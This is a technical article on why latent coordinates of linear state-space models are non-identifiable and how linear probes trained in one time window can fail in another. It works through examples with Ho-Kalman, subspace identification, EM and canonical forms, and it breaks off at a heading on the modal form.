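# Non-identifiable latent dynamics and the failure of linear probes across time windows

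## What a latent coordinate is and when a linear probe on it is well defined

Many time-series models explain recorded data with hidden variables. For example, a neuroscientist may summarise the activity of two hundred neurons with ten hidden variables that change over time, and a forecasting network may compress a month of electricity demand into a single vector. The vector of hidden variables is the *latent state*, its entries are *latent coordinates*, and the rule by which it changes over time, possibly with noise, is the *latent dynamics*. Analysts often divide a long record into contiguous *windows*, such as a recording day or a decade of text, and fit or encode each one as a unit. An *encoder* is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a window to its latent vector.

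To find out what such a vector represents, researchers train a *linear probe*, a linear regression or classifier that predicts a chosen quantity, such as hand speed, from the frozen vectors. Ideally, they would train the probe once and use it on every window. That works only if the same latent direction represents the same quantity in every window, and latent directions are largely arbitrary. Rotating the coordinates or mixing them with one another leaves every prediction about the recorded data unchanged, as long as the rest of the model is adjusted to match. Because the data therefore cannot determine which coordinates are right, statisticians say that the coordinates are not *identifiable*.

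An arbitrary choice of latent coordinates doesn't affect how well a linear probe works if the choice is the same for all windows, but if it differs from window to window, the probe can fail, and neither more data nor a larger encoder will fix it. Both claims follow from a few lines of linear algebra.

### The linear state-space model and its free coordinates

The simplest model with latent dynamics is the linear state-space model:

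x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the latent state, a vector of n numbers; u(t) is a known input, such as the voltage on a motor; and y(t) is what the instruments record. The transition matrix A carries the state forward, B adds the effect of the input, and the readout matrix C turns the state into a recording. The noise terms w(t) and v(t) are random draws with mean zero, independent over time, and Q is the covariance matrix of w(t). Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, wrote that the state "must always be regarded as an abstract quantity". Inputs and outputs have a physical meaning, but whoever writes the model chooses the coordinate system for x.

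To see how free the choice is, take any invertible n × n matrix T and define new coordinates z(t) = T x(t), so that x(t) = T⁻¹z(t). Multiply the first equation by T:

T x(t+1) = TA x(t) + TB u(t) + T w(t)

Now replace x by T⁻¹z wherever it stands, in both equations:

z(t+1) = (TAT⁻¹) z(t) + (TB) u(t) + T w(t)

y(t) = (CT⁻¹) z(t) + v(t)

This is again a linear state-space model, with matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. Its state noise T w(t) still has mean zero, and its covariance is TQTᵀ. If the first state had mean m and covariance P, it now has mean Tm and covariance TPTᵀ. Each recording y(t) is the same number as before, so the two models give the same probability to every possible record. A unit of input changes the recording k steps later by CAᵏ⁻¹B in the old model and by CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ⁻¹TB in the new one, and these are equal because each T⁻¹ cancels with a T. *An Interventional Perspective on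 Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (2023) shows the same cancellation for the transfer function, which describes the response to inputs of every frequency. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, state the result with the noise included and call T a *similarity transform*.

Two equivalent models can look different. Suppose that two hidden variables evolve separately, a slow one that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and a fast one that keeps 0.5. Their noise terms are independent, with variances 0.19 and 0.75, so both variables settle at variance 1. The instrument records their sum, y. The transition matrix A is then diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and the readout is C = (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives a transition matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, a readout of (0, √2), and correlated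 noise terms with variance 0.47 each and covariance −0.28. In the first model the two processes are separate and both reach the instrument directly, whereas in the second they drive each other and only one reaches it directly. No recording of y, however long, can distinguish the two models. For this reason *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) warns against reading causal structure off the zeros of a fitted A.

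The coordinate changes that leave a model's predictions unchanged form its *ambiguity group*, which some papers call gauge freedom. For the linear state-space model, the group contains every invertible T and so has n² continuous degrees of freedom, which is four in the example and a hundred for a ten-dimensional state. Kalman also proved a converse for noiseless, continuous-time systems whose matrices do not change over time. If two models have the same response to inputs, and both have the smallest state dimension that can produce it, they differ only by one constant T. A model has the smallest dimension when the inputs can push the state in every direction (*controllability*) and the outputs eventually reveal every direction (*observability*).

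Some quantities, called *invariants*, stay the same under every change of coordinates. They include the eigenvalues of A, which are 0.9 and 0.5 in both versions of the example and determine how fast disturbances decay. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues, 2025) adds the transfer function and the predictive distribution of the outputs. To remove the freedom in the choice of coordinates, it uses a *canonical form*, a rule that picks one model from each set of equivalent models.

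A model is identifiable when any two parameter values that generate the same distribution of data must be equal. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) stresses that this is a property of the model and not of any estimation method. A larger sample therefore cannot fix a lack of identifiability. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads whenever a hidden Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) makes the same point for a model with several regimes, whose shared latent coordinates stay non-unique even with unlimited data.

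Sattar and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to predict future outputs from past inputs and outputs. They compared its hidden layer with the Kalman filter's estimate of the state, which is the best linear estimate when the true A, B and C are known. They proved that some similarity transform aligns the two, up to an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length of the training record. More data reduce the error that remains after the transform, but do not reveal which transform it is.

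Extra assumptions can shrink the ambiguity group, but the obvious ones still allow rotations. If an analyst fixes the state-noise covariance Q, only transforms with TQTᵀ = Q remain possible. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* gives these as T = Q^½ O Q^−½, where O is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Standardising the latent state to unit variance similarly fixes the scale of the axes without ruling out rotations, as *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (2026) notes for a model of repeated ordinal responses. Gaussian noise is part of the reason, because a linear combination of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) proves that any invertible mixing of Gaussian innovations (the fresh noise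 at each step) leaves the likelihood unchanged, even when their mean and covariance vary with an observed side variable. With suitable non-Gaussian innovations, the ambiguity can shrink to reordering the components and shifting and rescaling each one separately.

Nonlinear models constrain their latent coordinates even less than linear models do. The notebook page *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007) explains that observations of a deterministic nonlinear system can determine its state only up to a smooth invertible change of coordinates. If that change is nonlinear, a linear probe can fail even within a single window. The linear case is therefore the favourable one, and any problems found there are more widespread in nonlinear models.

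### What a linear probe measures

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits an influential early use of probes to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of neural networks to measure how well each layer exposed the task's information. For a numerical label s and a latent vector z, the probe is a weight vector p, usually with an intercept, and its prediction is pᵀz. The usual score is

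R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of s)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average of s scores 0. The score has no lower bound, and on data unlike its training data a probe can do far worse than predicting the average. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, therefore cuts off its reported values at −1.

A high R² is weaker evidence of a linear representation than it seems. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed networks with random, untrained weights for two known latent variables, and R² came close to 1 once the networks were about a hundred units wide. With enough varied features, some weighted sum will match almost any smooth target on a given dataset. They propose stricter tests, including training the probe under one condition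 and scoring it under another, as happens when a probe trained on one time window is applied to a different one.

Suppose now that the label is a linear function of the true state, s = aᵀx, and that the encoder delivers z = Tx with an unknown T. Since x = T⁻¹z,

s = aᵀT⁻¹z = (T⁻ᵀa)ᵀz

where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The weights p = T⁻ᵀa reproduce the label exactly. Ordinary least squares finds them without anyone knowing T, because the regression works with z and s alone. This is *shared ambiguity*: one unknown coordinate change, the same for every window, which the probe absorbs into its weights during training. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, put it more generally. If a coordinate change g turns the hidden vector h into g(h), then the probe f∘g⁻¹ gives the new vectors the same scores that f gave the old ones. They go on to ask which families of probe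 are closed under such changes, and linear probes with an intercept are one of them.

Lee and Kondor's theorem, however, concerns separate networks. If the final linear layers of two networks give identical scores on every input, their last hidden states differ by one invertible linear map, provided that the hidden states span the whole space and the readout matrices have full rank. A suitable probe therefore exists for each network, with equal accuracy, but the probes have different weights. Using the first network's probe weights on the second without applying the map will read out something else.

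Plain least squares absorbs T into the weights exactly. A *ridge* penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the error, prevents this for most transforms. A rotation preserves the length of the weight vector, and therefore the penalty, but a general T changes both. For example, if a coordinate has unit variance and predicts the label perfectly, a ridge probe that adds 0.1 times the squared weight to the mean squared error reaches an R² of 0.99. Shrinking the coordinate by a factor of ten destroys no information, but the weight would have to be ten times as large to give the same predictions. The penalty keeps the weight smaller than that, and R² drops to 0.17. A ridge probe can therefore score badly after a shared and otherwise harmless change of units.

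### One probe for several windows

Let the coordinate change now depend on the window, so that window i delivers z = Tᵢx. This is *window-specific ambiguity*. Within window i the correct weights are Tᵢ⁻ᵀa. A single probe p is exact in all windows only if

p = Tᵢ⁻ᵀa for every i

provided that the states in each window vary in all n directions. The condition concerns the label as much as the transforms. If the Tᵢ differ only in how they mix the second coordinate with the third, a probe for the first coordinate carries over untouched. For every linear label to carry over, all the Tᵢ must be equal.

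Two dimensions are enough to see how fast things go wrong. Let the two true coordinates be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the label be s = x₁. In the first window z = x, so training gives the probe p = (1, 0). In the second window the coordinates are rotated by an angle θ, and the first entry of z is cos θ · x₁ − sin θ · x₂. The old probe predicts that entry, and its error is (1 − cos θ)x₁ + sin θ · x₂. The mean squared error is therefore

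(1 − cos θ)² + sin²θ = 2 − 2cos θ

and because s has variance 1, R² = 2cos θ − 1. At 60 degrees the probe is already no better than guessing the average, although its predictions still have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. At 90 degrees R² is −1.

Training on both windows together helps only partly. The correct weights are (1, 0) in one window and (cos θ, sin θ) in the other. With unit-variance coordinates and equal amounts of data from each window, the least-squares solution is the average of the two. R² is the squared length of that average, cos²(θ/2), both overall and within each window.

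| Rotation of the second window | R² there of a probe from the first window | R² of a probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90° | −1 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −3 | 0 |

The same averaging makes a single probe fail when there are many windows. Suppose each window has its own rotation, drawn independently and uniformly from all angles. The correct weight vectors are then spread evenly around a circle, so their population average is zero. The best single linear probe has zero weights and always predicts the mean, which gives an R² of 0. For N training windows with unlimited data in each, the average weight vector has an expected squared length of 1/N. With ten windows, the expected R² is 0.1 on the training windows and −0.1 on new ones. More samples per window give a more precise estimate of this average, which is still useless for prediction,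 and more windows bring the average closer to zero.

A larger probe does little better if it receives one state vector at a time. A uniformly random rotation removes the information in the direction of z and preserves only its length. The length gives some information about the size of x₁ but none about its sign, so if the states are Gaussian, the best prediction of x₁ is still zero.

A probe that takes the whole window as input has more information, because relations between the states in a window can survive the rotation. In the example with the slow and the fast variable, successive states are most strongly correlated along the slow direction, whatever the rotation. A nonlinear function of the whole window can find that direction and recover x₁ up to its sign. If it also has the readout matrix, it can determine the sign, since the slow variable enters the recording with a positive weight.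 This method depends on the dynamics, and it would fail if both variables decayed at the same rate and had the same noise, because no direction would be distinguishable from the others.

Uniformly random rotations are a limiting case. An estimation routine applied to similar data in successive windows may well return similar coordinates, and the losses are then closer to those in the top rows of the table. Considering only rotations is less restrictive than it seems, because if an analyst standardises the latent vectors in each window to have identity covariance, the remaining coordinate changes between windows satisfy TTᵀ = I and are therefore rotations and reflections.

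### Where window-specific ambiguity comes from

The most obvious reason latent coordinates differ between windows is that a separate model was fitted to each one. When an analyst fits a new state-space model to each window, the coordinates depend on the output of the estimation routine, often a singular value decomposition, and the likelihood does not require them to match across windows. Neural networks can have the same problem. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) describes how different training runs can reach equally good values of the objective with representations that differ in structure and interpretation.

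A single model fitted to all windows can have the same problem if its parameters vary with the window. For a system whose matrices change over time, Kalman let the coordinate change T(t) depend on time too, with the transition and readout matrices changing to compensate. Similarly, if a modern model computes a separate transition matrix Aᵢ and readout Cᵢ for each window, replacing them with TᵢAᵢTᵢ⁻¹ and CᵢTᵢ⁻¹ leaves the fit unchanged, even when Tᵢ differs between windows. Only a penalty, a prior or a restriction on how the network produces the matrices could rule out or disfavor such a replacement.

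Using the same transition matrix A and readout C in every window removes this freedom. Let M be the coordinate change from one window's latent space to another's. Sharing C requires CM = C, and sharing A requires MA = AM, so CAᵏM = CAᵏ for every k. If the outputs reveal every direction of the state, M must be the identity. The latent coordinates are then unknown only up to a single change of coordinates T, which all windows share.

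A common readout alone constrains the coordinates less. In the rotated version of the earlier example, the readout is (0, √2). If the transition matrix can vary freely by window, the condition CM = C still fixes the second coordinate, which the instrument records, but the first can become any mixture of the two from one window to the next, as long as the change is invertible. A probe on the second coordinate will therefore carry over between windows, but a probe on the first may not.

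Differences in the data between windows can reduce the ambiguity when all windows share the same matrices. *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* studies systems driven by unobserved inputs with independent components, whose variances change between environments while A, B and C stay fixed. With enough variation across environments, the data determine how inputs map to outputs, up to the order and scale of the input components. In simulations where the environments differed most cleanly, the recovered inputs had average correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 with the true ones, compared with 0.41 to 0.94 in the other settings. Those simulations had no observation noise, and the result applies to the inputs rather than the state, for which T remains arbitrary.

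An encoder that is trained once and then frozen is a single function of its input. The training loss may be the same for the encoder f and a rotated version g∘f, but g is then the same for every window, and a probe trained on the encoder's output compensates for it. An ambiguity in the loss therefore need not vary by window. In principle it could, because a flexible encoder might detect which window its input came from and rotate the output accordingly, and a decoder with access to the same cue could undo the rotation without raising the training loss. Whether trained encoders do this is an empirical question.

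### Lost information and real change

When a probe works in one window and fails in the next, the latent coordinates may have rotated, the label may be missing from the latent vector, or the system itself may have changed. These causes have different remedies, and a single R² does not distinguish them.

An invertible T preserves information, so if only the coordinates have changed, a new linear probe trained inside the failing window should do as well as the old one did in its original window. Refitting does not help if the encoder has discarded the quantity. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports what looks like a case of this in DINOv3-base, a frozen vision model probed for physical quantities. The error was larger in the intense regime of the physical system than in the moderate one, and replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network or a small Transformer did not remove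 the deterioration. The paper concludes that the frozen representation resolves the relevant variation poorly. The linear probe's failure alone would have been weak evidence for that conclusion, since the *Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

One kind of real change in the system is a change in its dynamics. For example, if the fast variable keeps 0.2 of its value at each step instead of 0.5, the eigenvalues of A change, which no similarity transform can cause. An analyst can check for this without labels by comparing the eigenvalues of the fitted models. If they differ by more than their estimation error, the dynamics have changed, though the coordinates may also have changed.

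A probe can also fail because the label's relation to the state has changed. Suppose that s = a₁ᵀx in one window and s = a₂ᵀx in another, with the coordinates fixed. The correct weights move from a₁ to a₂, and an analyst who has only latent vectors and labels can't distinguish this from a rotation of the coordinates. A refitted probe succeeds in both cases. If the underlying system stayed the same, the analyst can use the fitted models to distinguish them. Let O be the matrix that stacks C, CA, CA² and so on. Two fits of one system satisfy O₁ = O₂M, where M is the coordinate change from the first latent space to the second, so an analyst can solve for M without labels. The probe p from the first window should then become M⁻ᵀp in the second. If the converted probe works, the coordinate change caused the failure. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, and M is accurate, the label's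 relation to the state has changed.

R² can also fall because its denominator, the label's variance, shrinks. A probe with a mean squared error of 0.1 scores 0.9 in a window where the label has variance 1. With the same error, it scores −1 in a window where the variance is 0.05, the same score that a 90-degree rotation produced above. Anyone who compares probes across windows should report the raw error and the score of a probe refitted in each window alongside R².

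## A linear state-space model refitted on every window

When a linear state-space model is refitted on every window, its latent coordinates can depend on minor details of the estimation, such as the sign a software library gives to a vector or the time step at which the record starts.

### The Ho-Kalman algorithm on a damped oscillator

For systems with a known input, the classical routine is the Ho-Kalman algorithm of 1966. It starts from the *Markov parameters* CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which are the responses one, two, three and more steps after a unit input. An analyst can estimate them by regressing outputs on past inputs, and they do not depend on the latent coordinates. Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, set out the remaining steps:

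1. Arrange the Markov parameters in a *Hankel matrix* H, with CB in the top left corner and each step to the right or downwards moving one step later in time. This matrix equals the product OK, where O stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, and K places B, AB, A²B and so on side by side.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ, keep the n largest singular values, and set O = UΣ^½ and K = Σ^½Vᵀ.
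3. Read C from the top of O and B from the left of K.
4. Build a second Hankel matrix H⁺ that starts one step later. Since H⁺ = OAK, the transition matrix is A = O†H⁺K†, where † marks the pseudo-inverse.

Step 2 sets the coordinates. For every invertible T, OK = (OT⁻¹)(TK), so H does not determine O and K separately. Splitting Σ evenly between O and K gives a *balanced* model, which orders the states by their effect on the input-output behaviour.

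For example, a damped oscillator whose transition matrix A has eigenvalues 0.9e^(±iπ/6) turns its state by 30 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth at each step, so a cycle lasts twelve steps. In the most natural coordinates, A has rows (0.779, −0.450) and (0.450, 0.779). The input drives the first coordinate, and the instrument records that same coordinate, so C = (1, 0). The second coordinate lags the first by a quarter of a cycle.

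The first four Markov parameters are 1, 0.779, 0.405 and 0, which are enough to recover the system when the values are exact. H has rows (1, 0.779) and (0.779, 0.405), with singular values 1.537 and 0.132. H⁺ has rows (0.779, 0.405) and (0.405, 0). Steps 2 to 4 then give the "first fit" in the table below. Its A looks nothing like the original A, although the eigenvalues and the recordings are the same.

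The decomposition also leaves the sign of each pair of singular vectors undetermined. Replacing a column u of U and the matching column v of V with −u and −v leaves UΣVᵀ unchanged. A model with n states therefore has 2ⁿ equally valid sign patterns, or 1,024 for ten states. The "second fit" uses the same four numbers as the first, but the routine returned the second pair of singular vectors with opposite signs.

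| | Original coordinates | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0.779, −0.450), (0.450, 0.779) | (0.590, 0.488), (−0.488, 0.969) | (0.590, −0.488), (0.488, 0.969) |
| C | (1, 0) | (1.021, −0.206) | (1.021, 0.206) |
| Eigenvalues of A | 0.779 ± 0.450i | 0.779 ± 0.450i | 0.779 ± 0.450i |
| State three steps after a unit input | (0.405, 0.701) | (0.269, −0.633) | (0.269, 0.633) |
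| Recording at that step | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Correct probe weights for x₁ | (1, 0) | (1.021, −0.206) | (1.021, 0.206) |
| Correct probe weights for x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.206, −1.021) | (0.206, 1.021) |

Suppose the two fits belong to successive windows, and the analyst trains a probe in the first window and applies it in the second. Suppose also that independent noise with variance 0.19 in each original coordinate keeps the oscillator moving, so x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the label is x₂, the old probe predicts 0.420x₁ − 1.085x₂ in the second window, with a mean squared error of 4.52 and an R² of −3.52. The oscillator has not changed, and a probe retrained in the second window would predict x₂ exactly.

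With x₁ as the label, the same sign flip reduces the old probe's accuracy much less. The probe predicts 1.085x₁ − 0.420x₂, and R² is 0.82, because the first latent coordinate carries most of x₁ and its sign did not change. An analyst who tested only this label might conclude that the coordinates carry over from window to window.

Oymak and Ozay had to allow for this freedom when they proved that the algorithm tolerates noise. If the errors in the Markov parameters are small enough, the estimated A, B and C are close to those of the true balanced model, but only after an unknown orthogonal matrix realigns the axes. In their simulations, they therefore compared the input-output behaviour of whole systems rather than the fitted matrices.

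Sign flips also occur when analysts repeatedly apply principal component analysis (PCA) to a growing or moving window of data. In *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis*, Damask (2019) describes a linear regression on principal components that is rerun as new data arrive. A component's coefficient can flip sign between runs even when its magnitude stays the same, which makes the history of the coefficients uninterpretable. Damask adds that the components' orientation can depend on hardware and software and is sensitive to small changes in the data.

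His remedy sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. For each one in turn, it reverses the vector if it points away from its reference axis, then rotates the whole basis to bring the vector onto that axis. This makes the signs consistent, but not correct in any physical sense. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis: Improved Directional Statistics* (Damask, 2024) extends the method to track rotations through a full circle, but recommends the original version for regression. Neither version keeps the coordinates fixed if the axes turn between windows.

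### Subspace identification and nearly equal singular values

Many recordings have no known input, so *subspace identification* must work from the outputs alone. *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hines, Spillard and Martin, 2025) gives a simple version. The analyst stacks L successive outputs into a column, starts the next column one step later, and continues to the end of the record. Each column equals Ox(t) plus noise, with O built as before, so the whole matrix is H = OX plus noise, where the columns of X are the states.

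In the singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ, the first n columns of U estimate the column space of O, and the first n rows of ΣVᵀ estimate the states. Regressing each state on the previous one gives A, and regressing the recordings on the states gives C. When there is an input, established methods such as N4SID and MOESP first remove its contribution by projection.

The signs are still free, as before, but nearly equal singular values cause a larger problem. If two singular values are equal, applying any rotation to the two left singular vectors within their plane, and the same rotation to the right ones, gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are only close, small features of the data determine the axes.

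This happens easily with an oscillator. Without damping and noise, the recording in the example is a pure sine wave with a period of twelve steps. If each column of H holds twelve consecutive samples, the columns of O are orthogonal and equally long, so O scales every direction in the plane equally. With a hundred columns in H, the two singular values differ by less than 2 per cent, entirely because of the incomplete cycle at the end of the record. The first latent axis points to the oscillator's phase at the midpoint of the record.

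Starting the record one step later therefore rotates both latent axes by 30 degrees, even though the two records share 99 of their 100 columns. If the signs are consistent, a probe from the first record would have an R² of about 0.73 on the second, by the formula 2cos θ − 1 from the previous section. A delay of three steps, a quarter of a cycle, lowers it to about −1. If the number of columns is a multiple of six, the singular values are exactly equal, and rounding error determines the axes.

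The Davis-Kahan theorem, a standard result on how errors in a matrix change its eigenvectors, describes this sensitivity in general. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove the following form for a symmetric matrix:

sin(angle between true and estimated eigenvector) ≤ 2 × (size of the error in the matrix) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue)

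They also extend the result to singular vectors, for which the gap is between squared singular values. When the gap is as small as the error, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, calculate that the classical version requires a gap of about 157 times the norm of the noise to guarantee an error of 0.01.

For a group of eigenvectors, the relevant gap is between the group's eigenvalues and all the others. The sine wave's two directions have singular values far from zero, while the rest are zero, so the data determine the plane they span well and only the axes within it are unstable. Yu and colleagues show that an analyst can recover such a group up to an orthogonal matrix.

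### Expectation-maximisation and its starting point

The other common routine, expectation-maximisation (EM), searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood. It starts from a guess at them, estimates the states under the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters from those states by regression, and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising. EM doesn't require a singular value decomposition, but the final coordinates depend on that initial guess.

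Suppose two runs on the same window start from equivalent models, one with matrices A and C and the other with TAT⁻¹ and CT⁻¹, with the noise and the first state transformed to match. The second run's state estimates are then T times the first run's. If the routine puts no restrictions on the matrices, regression on those estimates gives updated matrices that are related by the same T. This repeats at every iteration, so the two runs converge to equally good models whose coordinates still differ by T.

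EM runs can also end in different local optima, a weakness that Hines and colleagues contrast with subspace identification. The resulting models can then have different eigenvalues, in which case no change of coordinates will make them match. Starting each window from the previous window's estimates should keep successive coordinates close when the data change little, but the likelihood does not penalize gradual drift over many windows.

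### One basis for the whole series

TimeCluster, a tool for visually exploring long time series, fits one basis to the whole series instead of refitting on every window. It slides a short window along the series, treats each window as a vector, and reduces those vectors to two dimensions with PCA or another method. In the plot, a periodic signal traces a loop and an anomaly departs from the usual path.

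Hines and colleagues proved that the PCA version of TimeCluster is equivalent to subspace identification. TimeCluster places each window in a row, whereas subspace identification places it in a column, so one data matrix is the transpose of the other. If H = UΣVᵀ, then Hᵀ = VΣUᵀ, so both matrices have the same singular vectors, and the principal component coordinates of the windows are the state estimates.

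Hines and colleagues tested the equivalence on a synthetic AR(2) process, in which each value depends linearly on the previous two values plus noise. The process has a two-dimensional state, and they used windows of two steps and two principal components. The embeddings from the two methods matched after a shift along the horizontal axis and a mirror reflection. Embeddings of the seasonal part of the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record also matched after a shift and a reflection. They judged the match by plotting the embeddings together and did not report a numerical measure of the error.

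The shift probably arises because PCA routines usually subtract the mean and a plain singular value decomposition does not. The reflection is the sign ambiguity, and it appeared even though the two methods are mathematically the same and were applied to the same series. A probe trained on one embedding and applied to the other would have used the mirrored coordinate with the wrong sign.

Within either embedding, however, all windows share the same ambiguity, because each method computes one decomposition for the entire series and projects every short window onto the same columns of U. If an analyst instead decomposed each segment of the series separately, each segment would have its own U and its own ambiguity.

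When the system changes, a single basis is a compromise between early and late data, and it may omit a direction that matters only in the last segment. A refitted basis adapts, but its coordinates are no longer comparable with the earlier ones. Hines and colleagues suggest a streaming version of TimeCluster that updates the decomposition as data arrive. Its plot would mix points in different coordinates unless it also re-projected the old windows.

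### What survives refitting

DePasquale Lab's *Understanding Non-Identifiability in Linear Dynamical Systems*, a tutorial for the Julia package StateSpaceDynamics.jl, lets readers check numerically which quantities depend on the coordinates. Its reference model has three states and eight outputs and generates 200 time steps of data. The code then makes six transformed copies of the model, three by rotation, two by swapping axes, and one by rescaling with a sign flip.

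All six copies have the same log-likelihood as the original, −826.154686, apart from rounding differences of about 10⁻¹³. The tutorial evaluates this number at each model's own best estimate of the states, so it is not quite the likelihood of the data alone, but by the algebra in the previous section, the likelihoods of the data alone must also be equal. On 100 new time steps, the original and one rotated copy reconstruct the data with the same mean squared error, 0.084133.

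The parameters differ considerably. The first diagonal entry of A, which a reader might take for the persistence of "state 1", is 0.9 in the original and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the copies. The eigenvalues, 0.7 and 0.85 ± 0.087i, agree to within 10⁻¹⁵, and the spaces spanned by the columns of C agree to the three decimals of a degree that the code prints. A rotation-only alignment restores the original states for every copy except the rescaled one, where a relative error of 0.71 remains. The tutorial constructs the copies from a known model, so it shows that they are equivalent but does not measure how much independent refits would differ.

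For the damped oscillator, the damping and the frequency do not depend on the choice of state coordinates. The eigenvalues of A have magnitude 0.9, so 90% of the amplitude remains after each step, and their angle of 30 degrees gives the twelve-step cycle. Both quantities describe the dynamics over a whole window, and the analyst calculates them from the fitted A without a probe. The model's noise-free estimate of the recording, C times the state, does not depend on the coordinates either.

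With finite data, even these quantities agree only up to estimation error. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm*, studied the eigenvalues because they do not depend on the coordinates. They proved that, with high probability, the error shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n)), where T here is the length of the record and n is the number of states. This guarantee is weak, because halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data for two states and about a million times as much for ten.

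The rate is slow because it covers the worst case, in which eigenvalues coincide and a small error in A can move them a long way. A well-separated eigenvalue moves roughly in proportion to the error in A, which shrinks like 1/√T. In Sun and Wang's simulations of a system with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, the error fell steadily as the record grew from 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

Refitting does not preserve the value of "state 1", no matter how long the record is. Three steps after the same unit input, the value is 0.405 in the oscillator's original coordinates, 0.269 in both of the fits above, and −0.269 in an equally valid fit with the first sign reversed.

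## Canonical forms for linear state-space models

A canonical form picks one model from each set of equivalent ones, which makes separately fitted models comparable. An analyst can fit each window with any routine and then convert the fit using only that window's matrices, without labels. If two windows contain the same system, the converted models agree up to estimation error, and a probe trained on the converted states of one window works on the other.

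### Counting the free parameters

If the input has no direct effect on the recording at the same step, the transfer function, one of the invariants from the first section, is

G(λ) = C(λI − A)⁻¹B = CB/λ + CAB/λ² + CA²B/λ³ + …

where λ is a complex variable. The numerators on the right are the Markov parameters, which are likewise invariants.

For the damped oscillator of the previous section, G(λ) = (λ − 0.779)/(λ² − 1.559λ + 0.81). The denominator is the characteristic polynomial of A, so its roots are the eigenvalues of A. It also gives a recursion for the Markov parameters, in which each one is 1.559 times the previous one minus 0.81 times the one before that. The first two parameters are 1 and 0.779, so the next two are 0.405 and 0. An analyst who has estimated these four numbers can solve two linear equations for the coefficients 1.559 and 0.81 without constructing a latent state.

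With one input and one output, the transfer function of an n-state system has 2n free coefficients, n in the denominator and n in the numerator. The matrices A, B and C have n² + 2n entries. The difference, n², is the number of degrees of freedom in T. A canonical form therefore reduces the number of free parameters from 8 to 4 for the oscillator, and from 120 to 20 for a ten-state model.

### The controller companion form

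The controller companion form uses the 2n coefficients as matrix entries. If the characteristic polynomial is λⁿ + aₙ₋₁λⁿ⁻¹ + … + a₀, the converted A has ones just above the diagonal, −a₀, −a₁, …, −aₙ₋₁ in the bottom row, and zeros elsewhere. B is (0, …, 0, 1), and C contains the numerator coefficients, starting with the constant term. For the oscillator, A has rows (0, 1) and (−0.81, 1.559), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.779, 1).

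To convert the states as well, the analyst forms the matrix K = [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B], builds the corresponding matrix K_c from the companion form, and computes T = K_cK⁻¹. This works whenever K is invertible, which for a single input is the definition of controllability.

The two Ho-Kalman fits in the previous section had different matrices, and their states three steps after a unit input were (0.269, −0.633) and (0.269, 0.633). In both fits, A has trace 1.559 and determinant 0.81, so they have the same companion form, in which both states become (1.559, 1.620). The weights for the lagging coordinate x₂ are then (0.450, 0) in both windows. A probe for x₂ fitted in one window therefore applies exactly in the other, whereas its R² was −3.52 when the sign flipped.

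This form leaves no choice in the sign or order of the coordinates. Bryutkin and colleagues count seven other canonical forms for systems with one input and one output. If the input is unknown, the analyst can build the coordinates from the readout instead. The states are then the noise-free recording Cx and its forecasts CAx, CA²x and so on.

The conversion becomes unreliable when K is nearly singular. In the first section's example, the slow variable keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and the fast one keeps 0.5. If an input drives the slow variable with weight 1 and the fast one with weight 0.01, the first companion coordinate is 2.5 times the slow variable minus 250 times the fast one. Any error in the estimate of the fast variable is therefore 250 times larger in that coordinate.

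The form also ties the scale of the state to the input. If wear halves an actuator's effect, B must still be (0, 1), so the companion coordinates double for the same physical state. A probe trained before the wear then predicts twice the correct value, which gives an R² of 0 for a label with mean zero.

### The modal form

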